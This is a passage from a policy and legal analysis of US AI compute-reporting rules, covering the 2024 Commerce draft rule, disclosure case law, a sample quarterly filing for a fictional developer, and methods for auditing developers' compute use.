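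On balance, a regulator should expect to need a warrant at both places if the developer refuses entry. This would be a small burden. The regulator could publish a plan to visit each of a dozen large developers twice a year, add some random visits, and take the plan to a judge whenever a company refused. *Patel* matters more for the rules on records. Courts might strike down a law that fined a developer for not opening its logs on the spot, but they would probably uphold one that let the developer contest the demand first.

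### Facts and opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that dictate what someone must say. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Courts review requirements to make commercial disclosures more leniently under *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Lu summarises the test as letting the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, if the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court applied those limits strictly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) and ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics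 opposed to abortion post notices about where to get one. The notices were accurate, but abortion was a controversial subject.

Lu thinks a requirement to report that a training run took place on certain dates with a certain amount of compute should easily hold up in court. The 2024 cloud rule was legally riskier because it also required companies to predict whether a customer's model could help with malicious hacking, even though they might not be able to see the model.

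In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state would publish the reports. The court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because a company could not fill in the form without taking a position on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

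Publication was not the whole problem. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The attorney general could ask for the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court still thought that the state was probably compelling speech, because it was making companies give opinions about what children might see. Confidentiality and factual content therefore help a filing in different ways:

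| | A fact ("we hold 60,000 chips") | An opinion ("this model could help terrorists") |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in confidence | Easiest to defend, on the reasoning of *Morton Salt* | At risk after *NetChoice* |
| Published | Usually defensible under *Zauderer*, unless it reveals a trade secret | Hardest to defend after *X Corp.* |

The line between fact and opinion is not always clear. A federal appeals court in the South upheld graphic health warnings on cigarettes in 2024, and Lu notes that it counted conclusions that follow from the facts as factual statements. A warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen might pass if good tests supported it. Biological weapons are also less politically divisive than hate speech.

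Lu points out that the figures a court would most readily let a regulator collect, such as hours of computing, may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by asking the developer for facts, such as which tests it ran and what the model scored, and forming its own opinion. An order to produce a risk assessment that the developer has already written also looks safer than a rule that makes it write one, since the opinion already exists.

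### Trade secrets

A company that gives its trade secrets to the government may have a claim for compensation if the government discloses them. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned health and safety data that pesticide makers had to submit before they could sell a product. The Supreme Court held that such data could be property, and that whether disclosing it required compensation depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing those submitted in that period could be a "taking", for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment. From 1978 the law expressly allowed officials to disclose much of the data. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after that change, because it knew the terms and still chose to sell pesticides.

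A confidential filing mostly avoids this problem, because a secret keeps its value when it is disclosed only to the regulator. But if the government promises confidentiality and then breaks the promise, it may have to compensate the company. A regulator that might want to publish some of what it collects, as Charnock and colleagues propose for internal use, should therefore say so before it receives the first filing.

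### xAI against California

The main test of an AI disclosure law so far is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Developers do not have to publish the data itself or the model's parameters.

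Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law destroyed its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) describes how xAI sought strict scrutiny by arguing that the state was regulating speech because of its viewpoint. xAI based this argument on legislators' statements that the summaries would help to identify bias in AI systems.

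In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms instead of showing what was special about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which probably weakened xAI's case. On speech, xAI had claimed that the information was useless to consumers, which Bernal wrote "strains credulity", as quoted by SoylentNews. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

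The ruling gives disclosure laws only limited support. Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and a better record could change the result on trade secrets. The law also covers models that developers released before it passed. Unlike Monsanto after 1978, those developers did not know the terms when they chose to sell.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the case for California from an organisation that normally defends speakers against the state. It argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI, and that transparency laws help people to make informed decisions. Industry groups have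 already persuaded judges to reject other state disclosure laws on free-speech grounds, as IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* reports, so the appeal matters well beyond training data.

A win for xAI would threaten laws that require developers to publish information. It would be less of a threat to confidential reports on compute, unless the court also limited what a company must tell the government in private.

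### Who can impose a fine

Many federal agencies used to fine companies through their own in-house judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not do this to a hedge fund manager it accused of fraud. The SEC's claim resembled those that English and American courts have long tried before juries, so the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial in federal court.

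A federal AI regulator would face the same objection if it tried to fine a developer for lying in a filing, since that looks much like fraud. A fine for filing late is easier to distinguish. In 1977 the court let OSHA impose penalties without a jury, reasoning that Congress had created a duty unknown to the common law. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision, but the majority read it narrowly, so a regulator would be unwise to depend on it.

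The safer course is to sue for the daily penalty in an ordinary federal court, as the FTC did against the salt companies. This is slower, and it favours a developer that can afford better lawyers than the government. The problem is mainly federal, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so California and New York can follow their own rules on juries.

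## The American plan for quarterly compute reports and what such a report should contain

The US government began asking AI developers about their largest training runs in January 2024, and that September it drafted a rule requiring quarterly reports. The rule never took effect because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. It is still the fullest federal attempt at a periodic report on compute, and anyone designing another can learn as much from its gaps as from its strengths.

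### From a registry to a draft rule

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed the more modest step of a registry, which would at least let the government know which large models existed. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley combined the two ideas in a framework for registration and licensing by an independent body.

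On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information under powers the president already had, without a new law from Congress. The order covered developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. It also covered anyone with a very large computing cluster, a group of machines connected closely enough to work on one job.

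The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for enforcing export controls, handled the work. On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new duty three days later. The main developers and computing providers had sent their first answers by the time the draft rule appeared, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Those answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the bureau learned from them.

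The Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. It had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. In February 2026 a public tracker still listed the rule as a proposal with no final version, so nobody has to file anything under it.

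Congress may replace the quarterly reporting plan. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026, would set duties that vary with a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would receive registrations and incident reports. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

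The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without her co-author. Her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. An official checking for this would need to know how a developer divides its compute between projects run by people and projects run by models, which is close to the information the 2024 draft was meant to collect.

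### Who would have had to report

The draft in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies and individuals to notify the bureau if they did, or planned to do within six months, either of two things. The first was a training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The second was acquiring or holding a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. The bureau intended to use a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, for which the order had set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

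The network speed determines which machines belong to one cluster. Machines A and C count as connected if both have a fast link to machine B, even without one to each other. The executive order had set a lower threshold of 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. The bureau dropped the single-data-centre condition, presumably because a company can train one model across several data centres if the links between them are fast enough.

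The cluster threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second was very high, but the draft did not specify the number format for counting operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, so it takes about 101,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chip works twice as fast in the 8-bit format, which developers also use for some training, so about 51,000 are enough.

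Tarnfield, the fictional developer, has 60,000 chips and trained its model in two parts. If the chips are H100s, its cluster is 40 percent below the threshold on the 16-bit reading and 19 percent above it on the other. Each training run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a lawyer who chose the 16-bit reading could have advised Tarnfield to file nothing.

In September 2024 the bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all existing models had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It was sensible for the bureau to start setting up the reporting requirement before most of the companies it would cover had anything to report.

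### Notices, questions and deadlines

The first notice would have been short, and the bureau would have followed it with detailed questions.

| What the company sends | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of reportable activity in the past quarter or planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
| A corrected version of an incomplete filing | Within 14 days of each request |
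| Answers to questions about unclear points | Within 7 days, unless the bureau allows longer |
| A statement that there is nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after a reportable one |

The requirement in the last row is a good idea and takes almost no effort to meet. When a company stops filing, an official cannot tell whether it has stopped training large models or decided to keep quiet. If the company must state in writing that it has nothing to report, it would have to lie to hide its training. But the duty applied only to companies that had already reported something, so a company that had never filed could stay silent.

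The bureau would have asked each company what training was under way or planned, who owned and held each model's parameters, and how the company protected the training and the parameters from intruders. It would also have asked for the results of red-team tests, in which specialists try to make a model do something dangerous. The bureau was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit flaws in software, or copy itself. Finally, it would have asked for any other information relevant to safety, reliability or national security.

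This arrangement let the bureau ask about things nobody had thought of in 2024. It also risked repeating the early trouble with railway accounts, because the bureau could ask different companies different questions, or change the questions every quarter, and get answers it could not compare.

### A defence law used for AI

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information to make sure that American industry can supply the country's defence. Under the act, the president can demand reports, require companies to keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect books and premises. The draft used only the power to demand reports.

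Conservative groups and some Republican politicians had argued since 2023 that Biden was stretching a law about supplies into a law about AI safety. The bureau answered that the armed forces would depend on these models in aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity, so the government needed to know who was making them, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. The Act expressly allows studies of what industry can do for defence, and under *Morton Salt* courts give agencies broad freedom to ask questions.

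That answer is convincing for a model the Pentagon might buy, but weaker for one that a company uses only to write its own code. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like regulating products than studying an industry. A permanent duty to report every quarter is also harder to call a "study" than a single survey. No court ruled on these questions before the order was revoked.

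The defence rationale could also give developers a reason to play down failed safety tests. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts pointed out that officials could use the answers to decide which models were secure enough to buy. A developer hoping for a military contract would then be reporting its failures to a possible customer.

The Act is also an unreliable basis for collecting data over many years. Congress renews most of it for a few years at a time, and the term in force in 2024 ran only to September 2025. One president created the reporting duty by order, and the next president removed it the same way. A regulator that wants to compare this year's filings with those from five years ago needs a dedicated statute.

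The Act's penalties are also outdated. Someone who wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prison might worry the executive who signs the form, but a prosecutor has to prove intent, and the fine is too small to deter a company with thousands of expensive chips. The draft had no daily penalty for failing to file, such as the $100 a day that the FTC sought from the salt companies.

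### Burden and leaks

The bureau estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or about two weeks' work for one person. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reports would cost the industry $1 million a year. By comparison, a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 each.

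The estimate was probably too low, because the bureau had not limited the number of questions it could ask, and lawyers would have read every answer. But even ten times the estimated cost would have been small for these companies. It would be a greater burden under a low threshold that covered universities and start-ups, which have no compliance departments. That is a good reason to keep the threshold high, but it doesn't justify dropping the report altogether.

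Leaks are a more serious problem. A complete set of filings would show when each developer planned to train its next model, where its chips were and how it guarded the model's parameters. Competitors would want the training dates, and foreign intelligence services would want all of it. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. It planned to have companies send their notices to an email address. In 2023 hackers linked to China had read the email of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the bureau.

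Officials replied that the Act made the filings confidential. It bars publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, and an official who wilfully discloses a filing can go to prison. This protects developers against careless or dishonest officials but not against hackers. Collecting less information would protect them better. A regulator needs chip counts, dates and totals in its own files to compare companies, but it does not need a copy of each developer's security plan, which an examiner can read at the developer's office. The drawback is that examiners cannot put two companies' plans side by side.

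### How long 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes

A developer can work out its compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a well-run job might reach 40 percent of the theoretical speed. For 20,000 H100s:

20,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.40 ≈ 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second

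10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

The result depends heavily on the 40 percent. At 35 percent the same run takes 167 days, and at 45 percent it takes 130.

The other method starts from the model's parameters and the text it learns from, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens:

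6 × (500 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (33 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The two methods agree to within 1 percent, but this run is just below the threshold, so a developer could lawfully leave it out. The developer's choice of method can also determine whether the run exceeds the threshold. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them raises the six operations to eight and the total to 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The hardware method includes this repeated work, but the formula does not.

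Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula should include only that part. The bureau settled another counting question in a note that told companies to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without the note, a company could have counted them as one and halved its total. A usable form needs several more notes like this.

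### What counts as training

The formula works well for a model trained in a single pass over a fixed collection of text, but developers now do much more than that. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the ordinary running of a model, which takes two operations per parameter for each token instead of six. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model.

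Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters in this way. The model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the most useful quarter. Some of the text the model was first trained on came from another model with a trillion parameters.

| Work | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training, on 25 trillion tokens | 6 × 500 billion × 25 trillion | 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
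| Adjusting the model on its best attempts | 6 × 500 billion × 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Generating all the attempts | 2 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text | 2 × 1 trillion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The draft defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and named adjustments based on human feedback as an example. This clearly includes the first two rows. The attempts are probably part of the process too, since the model could not learn without them, but a developer could argue that it learns nothing while generating them. The last row is even harder to classify, because the larger model was not learning and might have written the text a year earlier for a different purpose. The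 definition also did not settle when one run ends and another begins, which is how Tarnfield escaped the requirement.

Ordinary use raises the same difficulty. Answering customers' questions is not training, but the developer may later train a model on the answers. Inference can also make a trained model more capable, because many models solve harder problems when given more computing time. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ considerably in capability.

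No single rule about what to include will suit every purpose, so the form should ask for each row separately. If a developer reports only one total, the developer decides what counts instead of the regulator. With separate rows, an official who later decides that generated attempts should count can add them to old filings as well as new ones.

### Reporting by model or by company

Regulators adopted compute thresholds because they had nothing better. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating what a model can do would be more direct, but developers often discover this only after training, or even after release. Belfield also warns that relying on compute would make less sense if better methods let developers get the same results with less compute, or if they could spread training across many sites.

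In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover companies rather than models. It could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, and that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole. For example, a thief who gets into a developer's network can take more than one model. A spending threshold also spares small developers who build on someone else's large model.

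Annual spending is a good basis for deciding which companies should file. Splitting a training run does not change a company's annual budget, and internal use can only be assessed for the company as a whole. But a conglomerate can assign costs to a subsidiary, a cheap rental deal lowers spending without reducing compute, and a company with a modest budget may still build something dangerous. Officials also cannot use a company's total budget to decide which model to test.

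Requiring each company to file a report that lists its models would deal with most of these problems. A company would have to file once its training across all models passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in twelve months, or once its research spending passed a set amount. It would then list every model that had taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, adding together all the runs behind it. Tarnfield would therefore gain nothing by splitting its training, whereas if each run were counted separately, it could keep a model of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations off the list by cutting the work into 14 pieces. The list would also stay short, since a company that uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations cannot have trained more than 50 models above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Small laboratories that train biological models would need the separate, lower threshold that the bureau planned.

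The regulator should be able to move these thresholds in both directions. The FRONTIER Act would allow the under secretary to raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them keeps the law from covering ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the regulator will need to lower the compute threshold.

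### Plans and results

Officials can use reports on plans to prepare and reports on results to learn what happened. The draft required some of each, but despite its six-month window, a developer could plan and finish a training run between two quarterly reports. Suppose a developer with 60,000 H100s decides on 20 April to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, too late for the 15 April notice. The run starts on 1 May and takes 49 days. The bureau first hears of it on 15 July, almost four weeks after it ended. If the bureau sends questions a week later, the answers are due on 21 August. By then the developer's staff could have been using the model for two months.

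The window made more sense for 20,000 chips, which need 146 days for the same run. As clusters grow, a quarterly notice of plans needs a supplement. The rule could require a developer to give notice within five days of approving a large run that was not in its last filing, and always before the run starts.

A company should not be penalized for an honest forecast that turned out wrong, so it helps to ask about decisions instead of expectations. For example, the report could ask which training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations management has approved as of a given date. Company documents can support the answer, and because it is closer to a fact than to an opinion, the requirement is easier to defend in court. The next report should then compare the plan with the result. If a developer approved a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reports one of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, it may have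 a good reason, but officials will want an explanation.

Developers have some reason to worry that reporting will lead to stricter controls. Belfield describes notice before training as a first step, after which regulators might require a risk assessment and eventually their approval, as they do for rocket launches. If Congress wants developers to be candid about their plans, the law should state that officials' right to know about a training run does not include the right to stop it.

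### What to publish

The numbers in individual filings should stay confidential, at least while they are new. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing them could push competitors to speed up. The public still has an interest in industry-wide figures, so a regulator could publish how many companies filed, how many models passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations and how much compute the industry used in total.

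When few companies file, published totals can reveal individual companies' figures. With three developers, any two could share their figures, subtract them from the total and learn the third's. One developer acting alone could learn the combined figure for its two rivals. To reduce this risk, the regulator could publish a range or wait a year before publishing, and withhold totals if fewer than five companies had filed. Given *Monsanto*, it should also announce these rules before the first filing.

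### Fixed fields and explanations

A fixed field is a box with a defined answer, such as the number of chips on a certain date. It suits anything officials want to compare or add up, and it is quick to read, which matters in an office with few specialists. A company can use a narrative answer to explain what a number cannot show, but also to bury a bad result deep in a long report.

Quarterly reports should record compute in fixed fields, but most safety test results do not yet suit that format. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warns that comparable transparency reports depend on methods that do not yet exist. Two developers may both report 60 percent on a test of hacking skill when one gave its model an hour per task and the other a day. If the form asked only for the score,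 these results would look comparable. The form should therefore ask for each test's name, version, conditions and score, and leave room for a short explanation.

A word limit helps both sides. The developer's lawyers have less to write, and officials have a better chance of finding the awkward sentence.

### Annual or quarterly

How often to collect a number depends mainly on how fast it changes. A number that doubles every four months grows by 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7 times, between quarterly filings and eightfold between annual ones. At that rate, a developer that started with 60,000 chips would have about 101,000 after a quarter and 480,000 after a year. An official with annual filings would see only the first and last of these numbers.

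Something that doubles only once a year grows 19 percent in a quarter, so the case for four filings a year is much weaker. Ownership, security arrangements and the rules for approving internal use probably change at about this pace. A developer could describe them once a year and report only important changes in between. Compute, training runs and internal use belong in the quarterly filing, and most of those figures should come straight from the systems the developer already uses to schedule its chips.

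### A model filing

The form below is an illustration and not part of any law or bill. The example entries show what Tarnfield would have filed on 15 July for April to June, assuming it has H100s that run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed during training. The first four fields and the last cover the whole company, and the others repeat for each model that has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

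| Field | Tarnfield's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Chips owned or rented on the last day of the quarter, by type and site | 60,000 H100s: 20,000 at the first site, 40,000 at the second |
| 2. Chips due within six months under signed contracts | None |
| 3. Chip-hours in the quarter, by use | 97 million: training 49%, internal use 28%, customers 9%, other work and idle time 14% |
| 4. Operations spent on training, all models | 6.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
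| 5. Model, and any earlier model it came from | T-2, developed from T-1 |
| 6. Every run behind the model, with dates and operations | 1 December to 5 May, 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>; 5 May to 23 June, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7. Total operations spent adjusting the model, and the counting method | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, from chip-hours |
| 8. Operations spent generating its training data, including by other models | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
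| 9. Further runs approved for the next six months, and any difference from the last filing | One of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, from September; the May run was not in the April filing |
| 10. Internal use: main tasks, and the share of changes to training code that a person reviews | Writing training code; 20% |
| 11. Safety tests: name, version, conditions and score | Two tests of hacking skill, results attached; no biological tests |
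| 12. Explanation of important changes, up to 500 words, with an executive's signature | New chips went mainly to training and internal use of T-2; signed by the chief technology officer |

An official reading this would look closely at field 7, because the two runs add up to more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and at field 10, because nobody reads four-fifths of the changes to the training code before they go in. Field 9 is odder, and somebody should ask why Tarnfield plans another run just below the old threshold.

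## Checking reports of compute use and training runs

A regulator can check a developer's filing by asking outsiders who keep their own records, as the SEC could have done with Madoff's trades. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the method compute accounting. The regulator estimates how much computing the developer's chips could have done, subtracts the uses the developer has declared, and asks about the rest.

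### Who holds the records

| Record | Who supplies it | What it can prove | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers, server builders, distributors, resellers | How many chips a company bought | The buyer may have resold or moved them |
| Cloud contracts and bills | Cloud companies | How many chip-hours a customer rented | One developer may rent under several names |
| Electricity use | Electricity companies, or meters at the site | Roughly how many chips were switched on | Power is a poor guide to the number of operations |
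| Satellite images | Commercial image companies, intelligence agencies | That a large data centre exists | The chips are indoors |
| Job-scheduler logs | The developer or its cloud company | Which job ran on which chips, and for how long | The company under inspection may write them |
| Staff interviews | Employees and contractors | What a job was for | Loyalty, fear and poor memory |

Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors that supply hundreds of smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider it impractical to track every chip and suggest tracing a random sample from the factory to the data centre. They rate document checks like this as weak on their own because sellers can forge the paperwork. The US government already holds export filings,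 but these record total shipments, not the chips a customer has on site today. For chips sold inside the country, a regulator would have to order sellers to supply similar figures.

Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the sales records, but they need to see the machines running. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking a company to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. This would interrupt little work, since one American research centre already replaces about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year.

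Cloud bills are better evidence than sales records, because a cloud provider that undercounts chip-hours loses money. But developers such as Google and Meta have their own data centres, and there are no cloud bills for the computing they do there.

Regulators can use a developer's electricity bills to check how many chips it reports. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A developer that reports 100,000 chips at one site should then draw about 140 megawatts. If the electricity company is supplying 200 megawatts, the developer would need to explain the extra 60, which could run about 43,000 more chips.

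Electricity is much less useful for showing how hard the chips worked. Baker and colleagues note that a chip can run at anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical speed, and no simple formula converts power into operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested an older Nvidia chip and found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work, along with other restrictions, the most an operator could hide fell to just under 6 percent of the machine's capacity.

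Satellite images help mainly with undeclared sites. They can show a new building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and officials can obtain them without the developer's cooperation. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger evidence.

The job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, keeps a log with far more detail than any outsider's record. But at a company with its own data centres, the log is also the least independent evidence. Staff can help to test it. The researchers on an undeclared project would know about it, and so would the managers who approved it and some data centre staff. An employee may also contradict a filing without knowing that anything is wrong, for example by mentioning that her team had 5,000 chips in March when the log shows 500. Large projects involve hundreds of people, but Baker and colleagues concede that a company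 might tell the truth only to a small, loyal group.

### A ledger for one year

Suppose a hypothetical developer called Larkmoor has 100,000 H100 chips for a whole year. If they run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they supply:

100,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

Larkmoor reports one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is about 8 percent of this. Such a low figure is not suspicious, because developers also use their chips for experiments and for running finished models. But Larkmoor has to account for the other 92 percent.

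Chip-hours are a better unit for the ledger than operations. Cloud companies bill in chip-hours, which also count the time a chip sits idle and performs no operations. Larkmoor had 876 million chip-hours in the year.

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 70 | 8% | Rerun parts of it |
| Experiments, failed runs and smaller runs | 219 | 25% | Scheduler logs, interviews with the teams |
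| Answering customers | 350 | 40% | Customers' bills |
| Internal use | 88 | 10% | Scheduler logs, interviews with users |
| Repairs and idle time | 105 | 12% | Repair records, power meters |
| Unexplained | 44 | 5% | Ask Larkmoor |
| Total | 876 | 100% | Chip count and dates of delivery |

At 40 percent of theoretical speed, the unexplained hours could have supplied 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is too little for a second run of 10<sup>26</sup> but more than enough for a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which Tarnfield had to start listing its models. The ledger would have to balance to within 0.8 percent to rule out an unreported run of that size, and even an honest company's logs would probably not be that accurate.

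The experiments are a bigger problem than the unexplained hours because they used enough chip-hours for three more runs as large as the declared one. Research uses a great deal of computing, and much of it is unsuccessful, so the regulator can't treat a large figure as evidence of concealment. But it can ask for a breakdown by project and a separate entry for every job above a million chip-hours.

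An inspector can use Larkmoor's sales to check the 350 million chip-hours it reported spending on answering customers. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters and customers paid for 125 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the work took 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the chips ran at about 10 percent of their theoretical speed. Low speeds are common in this kind of work because chips wait for requests and for data from memory. But if similar developers manage 20 percent, Larkmoor should have needed only half the hours, and the inspector would want to know what the chips did in the other half.

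Larkmoor could also overstate the chip-hours its declared run took. If it claimed 100 million instead of 70 million, that would imply the chips ran at 28 percent of their theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues describe one option, which is to assume an efficient run and credit only the hours it would have needed. Larkmoor would then have to explain the other 30 million hours, even if its run really had been that slow. The ledger also needs a rule for calculations that are repeated to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which these repeats raise a declared run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

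Electricity readings would not settle these questions. Kimpson and colleagues give a figure of just under 6 percent of theoretical capacity. If that held for Larkmoor's newer chips, it would amount to about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year, more than the whole declared run. The figure is an upper limit, so the true gap may be smaller, but it depends on far more access than an electricity bill gives.

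### Sampling the entries

An inspector checking Larkmoor's scheduler log would do better to pick random chip-hours, such as chip 48,113 at 3 a.m. on 9 May, than random jobs. The log might list hundreds of thousands of jobs, most of them tiny, so an inspector who picked jobs at random would spend the week on trivial tests. Picking chip-hours makes jobs that used more computing more likely to come up. For each chip-hour picked, Larkmoor would have to produce the log entry, the job's code or output, and somebody who worked on it.

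If 5 percent of the chip-hours have false descriptions, 60 random picks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 0.8 percent are false, the chance falls to 38 percent, and the inspector needs about 370 picks for a 95 percent chance. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises a false entry on seeing it. Larkmoor should therefore hand over or lock the log before the inspector makes the picks, so that it has no time to invent explanations for suspicious entries.

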